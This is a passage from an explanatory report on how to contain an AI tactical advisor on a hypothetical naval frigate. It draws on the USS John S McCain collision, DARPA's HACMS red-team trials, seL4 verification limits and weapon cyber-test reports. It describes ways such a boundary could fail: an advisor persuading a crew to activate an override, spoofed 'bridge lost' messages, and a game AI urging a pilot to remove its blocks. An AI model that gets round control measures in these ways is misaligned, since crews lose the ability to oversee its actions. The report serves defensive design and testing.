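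Sailors in aft steering, a station near the rudders, then took control, and the rudder swung 33 degrees to port. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* explains that the station was already set to that angle and the sailor steering there did not know. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau describes the same movement as a steering test. The tanker struck the ship 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's first call.

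One emergency setting contributed to the accident, but the bridge console also had a button marked "emergency override to manual", which nobody pressed. The NTSB found that pressing it would have restored control and probably avoided the collision.

Backup mode was only one contributor. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the US Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The Navy cited the crew's loss of situational awareness, failure to follow the navigation rules and limited knowledge of the controls. It later sent its destroyers new instructions for the system. Miller and colleagues reported that it also planned to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to new destroyers and to 32 existing ones over seven years.

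On McCain, every station had a person at it. Suppose the frigate's steering system had a similar backup mode, and an installer had registered the advisor as a station so that it could send requests. A captain who chose backup mode because of false alarms would also allow the advisor to take the helm, probably without realising it. The advisor should not count as a steering station in any mode.

### If nobody can answer

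Suppose a missile hits the frigate's bridge during the fight in the strait and kills or knocks out everyone there. The ship is moving at 12 metres per second towards a shoal 2,000 metres ahead. The advisor is undamaged and requests a turn that would clear the shoal, but the governing computer holds the request because no officer accepts it. The limiter only sounds an alarm because it is on its combat setting.

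By the earlier calculation, a turn must be ordered before the ship is 870 metres from the shoal. That leaves (2,000 − 870) ÷ 12, or about 94 seconds. Sailors at the steering gear might not gain control in that time. On McCain, aft steering took two to three minutes to gain control, although the ship was undamaged and the captain was there to give orders.

The frigate could survive this without widening the advisor's permissions. If nobody answered the limiter's alarm within 20 seconds, the limiter could return to its peacetime setting and turn the ship on its own. The tactical officer in the operations room could also be allowed to accept the advisor's request from her console if the bridge did not respond.

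But suppose smoke has filled the operations room too, and the attackers' boats are to port and a ferry is to starboard. The limiter's simple turn would take the ship toward the boats or the ferry. Only the advisor can compare the shoal with the contacts and pick a course between them. If the advisor's position data is still good, letting it steer is the better choice, because otherwise the ship will almost certainly run aground.

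An override that needs a person to activate it is useless if no person can. An automatic override would need a way to detect that the crew is incapacitated, such as checking whether anyone presses a button when asked. But a crew that was only busy could also trigger the override. McCain's bridge was quiet in the minutes before the collision, even though sailors were hurrying between the gauges. A broken button or a cut cable would also trigger the override, and an enemy who could imitate either fault could put the advisor in charge.

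The video game *Mass Effect 2* (2010) has a similar emergency. Aliens board a starship and abduct its crew while the captain is away. The ship's AI, EDI, is blocked from core systems and urges the pilot, Joker, to remove the blocks. He does, EDI opens the airlocks to expel the boarders, and the ship escapes. The blocks stay off, and EDI remains loyal because the writers made it so. Joker had to rely on advice from the program that would gain from his decision, which could also happen on a real ship.

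### Should the ship have one at all?

The best argument for a built-in override is that a desperate crew may improvise something worse. A sailor who believes the advisor can save the ship might plug its server into the steering network, or turn the engineer officer's key to let the maintenance account write at sea. Either could give the advisor control of far more than the rudder, and the crew might forget to undo it. Designers can test a built-in override beforehand and restrict it to what the emergency needs. The actions of McCain's captain are some evidence that people do change their controls under pressure, although he used a setting that the designers had supplied.

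The argument against an override is that it can be misused on any day, even if the emergency it was built for never comes. A sailor can activate it by mistake. An enemy can send a false message that the bridge is lost, and an advisor that reads the message may recommend activating the override. Officers who find the acceptance step tedious on busy nights may also get used to skipping it with the override, much as McCain's captain used backup mode to avoid functions he distrusted.

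An override also needs a connection between the advisor and the system it would control. The frigate already has one for steering, because the advisor's requests go to the governing computer. Weapons should have no override, because the advisor has no connection to the launchers, and the designers would have to build one whose safety depended on a switch.

Whether a steering override is worthwhile depends mostly on how often crews activate it needlessly. Suppose the emergency arises once in 10,000 deployments and the override then saves the ship half the time, which saves 5 ships per 100,000 deployments. If crews activate it needlessly once in 100 deployments, and 1 in 100 of those activations loses a ship, the override loses 10 ships per 100,000 deployments, twice as many as it saves. If a better design cuts needless activations to one in 1,000 deployments, the losses fall to 1 ship. These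 figures are invented. A navy could measure the actual rate of needless activation within a few years, but it might never observe the emergency.

### Comparing designs

Each common safeguard prevents a different kind of misuse, and each can fail when the ship is damaged.

| Design | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical key | A program or remote intruder activating the override | The key is on the wrecked bridge |
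| Two-person consent | One mistaken or deceived sailor acting alone | Only one sailor can respond, or both believe the same false display |
| Time limit | The override staying on for days | It expires in the middle of a turn |
| One function at a time | A steering emergency opening access to other systems | The manoeuvre also needs a change of speed |
| Automatic return to the former limits | The crew forgetting a limit, or restoring it wrongly | The handover itself moves the rudder |

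A key protects against software only if it physically completes a circuit. If a program reads the key's position to decide what to allow, a fault in that program can have the same effect as turning the key. A cover over the switch is a weaker precaution, mainly against accidental use. The US Army's *TM 9-6115-730-10*, a generator manual, describes a battle short switch under a cover that the operator must lift. The generator will not start unless the switch is off.

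Two-person consent is hardest to get during an emergency, which is why McCain's backup mode did not require it. The frigate could let the two people consent from anywhere aboard, with one key in the operations room and another at the steering gear. A lone survivor could still activate the override after a 20-second shipwide alarm, during which anyone else could cancel it. The ship would travel 240 metres in that time, which is acceptable if the survivor acts early in the 94 seconds.

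Besides expiring after a set time, an override can end automatically when an event occurs, such as an officer taking the helm. Caltrans' *Safety*, a set of equipment rules from California's transport department, says that closing an electrical cabinet's door must cancel the bypass and restore the interlock. The cabinet must also show visibly when the bypass is on. Above 500 volts, the rules require an interlock that nobody can bypass, and the frigate's weapons should have one too.

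Returning control needs more care on a ship than on a cabinet. McCain's rudder moved to the centre when control changed stations, and in a later transfer it moved to an angle already set at the new station. On the frigate, the rudder should hold its angle until the next controller's setting matches it. If the time limit expires during a turn, the turn should finish with the limiter on its peacetime setting before the advisor loses control.

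A reasonable override for the frigate would therefore remove only the need for an officer to accept a course, and only for two minutes. The governing computer would still check the depth of the water, and a person would still have to approve any speed the advisor requested. These checks would make some escapes impossible, but they would keep a bad request from stopping the engines. A horn and a large light would show that the override was on, since small green text was not enough on McCain.

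Crews would also have to practise using the override. In a merchant ship accident reported by MarineLink, the rudder swung hard to port after a change of control station, and the chief officer repeatedly pressed the ordinary control button. The master regained the rudder with the emergency override after about a minute, too late to avoid a collision. Frequent drills might prevent such a delay, but they could also make the override feel routine, so crews should drill in a simulator and the ship should report every real activation to the fleet. The Navy's system for tracking problems with major equipment contained no reports on McCain's type of navigation system until after McCain's collision, according to Miller and colleagues, although her crew had been restarting it for months.

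## Proof and testing: how to show that a boundary holds

Before a navy accepts that the frigate's advisor cannot steer, it needs a claim precise enough for someone to prove wrong. One candidate is that the advisor's output can change a rudder or engine order only through a request that the governing computer checks and an officer accepts, and cannot change a weapon order at all.

The claim is false if taken literally, because an officer can read a recommendation and give the order herself. The builders must either list the officer as a path or limit the claim to connections between machines. They must also state which settings the claim covers, because the emergency override removes the officer's acceptance step for two minutes. The version below covers only connections between machines, with the override off.

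To support the claim that a boundary holds, engineers build an assurance case, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram shows every connection to the advisor's server | Engineers follow the cables and read the configurations | A contractor adds a cable afterwards |
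| The one-way links carry nothing back | Inspection of both ends, and an attempt to send data backwards | Someone has run a second cable beside the link |
| The governing computer passes only valid requests that an officer has accepted | Code analysis, and tests with every kind of value | Nobody tried the one sequence that fails |
| No other program passes the advisor's output to core ship systems | Review of each program that receives it, such as the route planner | A programmer changes one of them later |
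| Programs sharing a computer affect each other only through declared channels | Proof of the separation kernel, and a check of its channel list | The ship's hardware differs from what the proof assumes |
| The ship runs the software that engineers examined | Comparison of installed files with approved copies | A setting outside those files has changed |

The whole claim fails if any row fails. If the navy is 99% sure of each row and the doubts are independent, there is still about a 6% chance that at least one row is wrong.

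*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes a tool called Resolute that builds part of an assurance case automatically. Their example is the claim that a drone executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. They split it into a claim about the encryption and a claim about the route from the decryption program to the controls. Resolute traces the route through a model of the system and updates the argument whenever the model changes. This would suit a ship whose software changes every few days, but the argument would omit any cable left out of the model.

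### HACMS: attacking a rebuilt helicopter

Resolute came out of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme that provides the best public evidence on whether a boundary like the frigate's can withstand a determined attack. The programme's aircraft project cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, an account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that worked on the project's operating systems.

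The main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Its mission computer communicated with the ground station, managed the camera, and passed commands to a flight control computer, which moved the controls. The frigate's governing computer passes courses to the autopilot in much the same way.

A red team, professional testers who act as attackers, first tested the original helicopter and compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory problems in components from outside suppliers. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that the testers moved from there to the flight control computer, and that Boeing's engineers had been confident the system was immune.

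The engineers then rebuilt the software in three phases, described in Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017):

1. They put the seL4 separation kernel under the existing mission software, which kept running on Linux in a virtual machine.
2. They split the mission software. They rewrote the part that handled flight in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, and left most of the camera software and the data logger in separate Linux partitions. New components checked that each command came from a genuine ground station with the right to give it.
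3. They rewrote the flight control computer's waypoint control and its input and output code, which an attacker would have to go through to reach the rest.

The red team had the design documents and source code throughout the project. DARPA gave the team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and every attempt failed. The team was then given access to the partition that ran the camera, as if it had already taken that partition over. It could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything beyond it.

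The test that started inside the camera partition is more relevant to a ship. The navy installs a tactical advisor aboard and gives it data, so the advisor doesn't have to break in. The frigate's builders need to know what happens if the advisor's server sends the most harmful messages it can, whether because of a fault, an enemy or the model itself.

### The flight tests

On 24 July 2015, the helicopter flew with the second-phase software and behaved as before. The final demonstration, on 9 February 2017, added two attacks. In the first, a device plugged into the data logger's USB socket acted as a keyboard and repeatedly sent the camera a command to fold away. This worked on the original software, but on the rebuilt helicopter seL4 confined the attack to the data logger's partition.

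The second attack simulated a supplier tampering with the camera software. In one mode, the helicopter circled whatever point the camera was aimed at, and the altered software reported a false point outside the permitted area. The kernel did not block this because the camera was allowed to send such points. A geo-fence, a limiter that checks the aircraft's position and velocity, made the helicopter circle in place before it crossed the boundary. The frigate's advisor could also send a bad course through its permitted path, so a limiter is needed even if the partition is perfect.

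According to DARPA, the red team also repeated its attack from inside a partition while two test pilots flew the helicopter, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it handled. Rockwell Collins describes the February attacks as prepared demonstrations, and Boeing wrote the second one. The flights are good evidence that the protections did not slow the aircraft down, but the six weeks of open-ended attack better support the claim that gaps were hard to find.

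In a smaller demonstration in April 2017, attackers who already controlled a Linux partition on a quadcopter started a program that copied itself until the partition crashed. The camera stopped working, but the aircraft kept flying and responding to its operator, who restarted the partition within seconds. An advisor could overload its own server in a similar way by accident, and this should do no more harm than the attack did.

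The red team reported finding no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. Cofer and colleagues quote its final report as calling the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA makes the stronger claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. The red team's wording is better supported, because the guarantee depends on conditions that the helicopter did not fully meet.

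### What HACMS did not cover

The flight control computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, because its hardware required it, and its innermost control loop stayed in the old C code. The engineers accepted this because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The frigate would need a similar compromise, since no navy will replace the software of every autopilot and engine controller to accommodate an advisor. But the compromise only works if the protected computer has no other outside connection. A maintenance laptop plugged straight into the frigate's autopilot would bypass the governing computer, so the proofs about that computer would not protect the autopilot.

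The requirements also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate operator may do with a military drone. They conceded that there is no simple remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

On the frigate, the officer of the watch is the authorised user. If she accepts a turn towards the fishing boats, the software should carry it out, and a proof that it does so correctly does not protect the fishermen. HACMS therefore provides no evidence about bad advice that a crew accepts.

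The project excluded attacks on the hardware, and it could not stop an enemy from jamming the radio link. Most of the published account also comes from the organisations that built or paid for the system. The red team is an important check on those organisations, but the public knows its verdict mostly through their reports.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

A test checks only some of the things a program might do, while a proof covers all of them, within its assumptions. The seL4 proof starts with an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. It then shows that a more detailed design behaves as the specification allows, that the C code behaves as the design allows and, on some processors, that the machine code matches the C. A computer program checks each step of the proof.

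Further proofs show that, under the specification, a program can change only what it has authority to change (integrity) and read only what it has authority to read (confidentiality). The code has these properties too, because it can only do what the specification allows. On the frigate, an integrity proof would rule out every way the advisor's partition could use a kernel bug to alter the helm program's memory, including ways nobody has thought of.

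The guarantee applies only to particular combinations of processor and settings. The entries below come from seL4's *Verified Configurations*, which also lists a few others.

| Processor type | Runs virtual machines? | What engineers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | No | Correct code, integrity, confidentiality, machine code |
| 32-bit Arm (Tegra TK1) | Yes | Correct code |
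| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Yes | Correct code; integrity proof in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive board) | No | Correct code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | No | Correct code |

No configuration on the full list combines virtual machines with a finished integrity proof. This matters because a navy would probably run an existing advisor inside a virtual machine, as Collins Aerospace did with its drone software. The rebuilt Little Bird also ran Linux virtual machines, on an Intel processor, and the list still has no verified configuration for that combination. The helicopter's partitions held up in testing, but they lacked the complete proof that DARPA's wording implies.

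seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the other conditions. The hardware must work as its makers describe. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Engineers have reviewed this code by hand, so the remaining risk is small compared with that of an ordinary operating system, but it is outside the proof.

Configuration errors are a more likely source of trouble on a ship. If an integrator mistakenly declares a channel from the advisor to the autopilot, the kernel will keep that channel open. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not produce a verified system, because system design and initialisation are key. On the frigate, somebody still has to compare the kernel's list of channels with the permission table, line by line.

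The confidentiality proof does not cover covert channels that rely on timing, which threaten the ship's secrets more than her steering. Sison (2026) cites an evaluation in which the x86 and Arm processors tested lacked ways to clear some of their internal state, so some of these channels could not be closed. Delay is a separate problem, because a governing computer that computes the right turn but sends it 20 seconds late can still put the ship aground. seL4's developers have not finished the proofs of the kernel's extensions for systems that mix critical and less critical real-time work, so engineers must measure the worst delay on the ship's own equipment.

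### Why a large model falls outside the proof

The graphics processors that run a large language model can bypass the main processor's memory checks. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or never misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. None of the verified configurations accounts for the extra hardware that could restrict them. Proving the graphics driver correct could close the gap, but such drivers are so large that this is probably impractical.

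The model itself is harder to prove correct, because engineers must first specify exactly what it should do. They can specify that a kernel must never let one partition write to another's memory, but nobody can write an equally exact specification of a good threat ranking. Even if a prover could handle the model's billions of numbers, there would be nothing to compare the model with.

Because the frigate's advisor has its own server, engineers need proofs only for the small programs that receive its output. The governing computer and the officer's helm program don't run a model, so they need no graphics processor. They could run directly on a kernel with a finished integrity proof if the navy chose a supported processor and used no virtual machines. The proof would then show that the gatekeeper's memory is isolated, but engineers would have to analyze the gatekeeper's rules separately.

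### What tests of weapons and ships have found

HACMS shows what a small team can achieve with years of work on one vehicle. The public record on ordinary weapons is worse, though much of it is old. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that testers playing the adversary took control of weapon systems relatively easily and operated largely undetected. According to a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Pentagon testers between 2012 and 2017 routinely found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the systems under development. One two-person team took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it.

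The most relevant finding for an advisory AI, quoted in AFCEA's *GAO*, is that one system kept out remote users "but not insiders and near-siders". A boundary that only blocks access from outside does not contain a program already inside. GAO also warned that the weaknesses the Pentagon knew about were probably a small part of the total, because its testing was limited.

These findings predate most current naval software and don't establish how secure a ship is today. The latest public evidence is in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, which mostly reports that it lacks data. Both combat systems for which Rebellion Defense is tailoring its Iris advisor are examples. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* states that there is too little data to assess how well either current family of Aegis software resists cyberattack. The Navy ran its cyber tests of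 the Ship Self-Defense System version fitted to the carrier Gerald R. Ford at a shore site not accredited for that purpose.

DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that cyber tests in March 2024 included "some testing" of the carrier's industrial control systems, a kind of operational technology. The ship was alongside a pier at the time and had first deployed ten months earlier. The Navy believes it now has enough data, but DOT&E disagrees, and no cyber test has yet taken place with the ship under way. A moored ship's engines and rudders are not doing their normal work, so testers would find it hard to see whether a false message could turn the ship.

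A separate trial in January 2025 simulated damage from four weapon hits. Checks beforehand revealed previously unknown dependencies between some auxiliary systems, which limited what the trial could simulate. The trial then revealed more hidden dependencies in vital systems, which affected the ship's ability to carry out its mission. The Navy had taken delivery of the carrier in 2017. If such dependencies can go unnoticed for over seven years on a ship that gets this much attention, a diagram is weak evidence that an advisor's server is separate from core ship systems.

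The Zumwalt-class destroyers had broader cyber tests between November 2022 and March 2023, covering both ordinary networks and industrial control systems, according to Defence Blog's *US Navy evaluates Zumwalt destroyer’s combat readiness*. The results are secret, so the public can't learn whether the boundaries held.

Tests are also less useful when they come late. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) finds that new ships often become available for realistic testing so late that sailors may first learn the ships' limits during exercises or deployments. None of these public reports describes a test of whether a decision aid in the combat system could reach the rudder. A navy that buys an advisor would have to ask for that test.

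### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers send the frigate's governing computer 300 requests that no officer has accepted, all similar to the ones the advisor makes at sea. None of them reaches the autopilot. If the true chance of a breach on each request is p, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If a gatekeeper blocks all 300 forbidden requests in a test, the testers can state with 95% confidence that it lets through no more than about 1% of such requests. A gatekeeper that let through 1% would pass that test only about one time in 20. After n trials with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

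A limit of 1% is not very reassuring. If the advisor made 50 requests a day that officers had not accepted, a 1% failure rate would mean that the ship turned without approval every other day. To show that this happens less than once in a six-month deployment, or about 9,000 requests, the testers would need about 27,000 clean trials. A computer can run those overnight, but putting tactical officers through 27,000 simulated attacks would take years. Testers will therefore measure how often crews accept bad advice with much less certainty than how often the gatekeeper fails.

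The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the ship will operate. Testers who try only the speeds officers usually request won't learn what happens when an officer requests zero speed, which could crash a program that divides by speed.

The figure is almost meaningless against an opponent who is searching for a gap. Suppose a request contains one of 360 courses, one of 31 speeds (0 to 30 knots) and one of 600 starting times, which gives about 6.7 million combinations. If exactly one of these gets through without acceptance, 300 random trials have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding it. The failure rate in normal use would be tiny, but an enemy who had found that combination by studying a captured copy of the program would succeed on every attempt.

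Because the frigate's requests have fixed fields, a test computer sending 100 requests a second could try all 6.7 million combinations in under 19 hours. It could not do this with free text, because there is no practical limit on what a sender can write. Even the complete run would cover only one situation, since the gatekeeper's answer may also depend on the ship's position and on earlier requests. Code analysis is still necessary to cover the others.

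The red team's six weeks on the Little Bird can't be turned into a failure rate either, because the attempts weren't independent samples. Each built on what the testers had learned from the last. Their failure indicates how hard it was for that team to find a gap in six weeks with full access to the source code, which is more useful than a percentage when the threat is a deliberate attack.

### What to test again after a change

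All this evidence applies to the ship as she was when engineers gathered it. The work needed after a change depends on which sub-claims the change affects.

| Change | Evidence that should still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the advisor | Cable inventory, one-way links, kernel, and gatekeeper tests that used arbitrary requests | How often officers accept its wrong advice, its load on shared power and cooling, and any trial that relied on the old version's behaviour |
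| New data feed | The gatekeeper's checks, if its software and inputs are the same | The direction of the new link, the account it uses, and the advisor's response to false or hostile data |
| New gatekeeper software | Cable inventory and one-way links | Every check it makes, including impossible values, crashes and delays |
| Refit | Little, until engineers have inspected the new installation | All cables and links, shared dependencies, the kernel's configuration on any new processor, and the limiter's distances if steering has changed |

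A model update needs little retesting only if the original testers assumed the advisor might do anything. If they replaced the advisor with a program that sent every kind of bad message, as the red team did from the camera partition, their result also applies to later versions. But if they just watched the current version behave well for a month, they need another month for the next one. The evidence about the crew does not apply to later versions in the same way, because a more persuasive advisor may get officers to accept more of its mistakes even if the boundary stays the same.

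Parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form a program can use, need particular attention when a data feed is added. DARPA attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers. A new feed to the advisor puts the advisor's parser at risk, and the boundary should contain any resulting damage. Adding a field to the requests the advisor sends changes the governing computer's parser. That parser is part of the boundary, so even a small addition justifies repeating the full set of tests.

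Navies already struggle to keep up with slower changes than these. The Navy plans six deliveries within one family of Aegis software and expects to finish testing that family in fiscal 2027. After the Zumwalt class began a refit for a new long-range missile, DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* reported that the Navy had no plan to update its survivability models, which did not match even the ships as originally built. The Navy cited budget and schedule shortfalls. Testing at this pace is too slow for an advisor that changes every few days, so the advisor's updates must leave the boundary unchanged.

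Replacing a computer can also invalidate a proof, even if the ship's own software stays the same. The Little Bird's engineers had to replace its mission processor because the old one lacked features that seL4 needed to run virtual machines. Twenty years into a frigate's life, a shipyard might instead have to replace a computer on which seL4 was verified, because the original part is no longer available, and find that seL4 has not been verified on the nearest substitute. seL4's developers say that verifying the kernel still takes longer than developing it, so the navy may have to choose between waiting for a new proof and sailing with a kernel that engineers have only tested.
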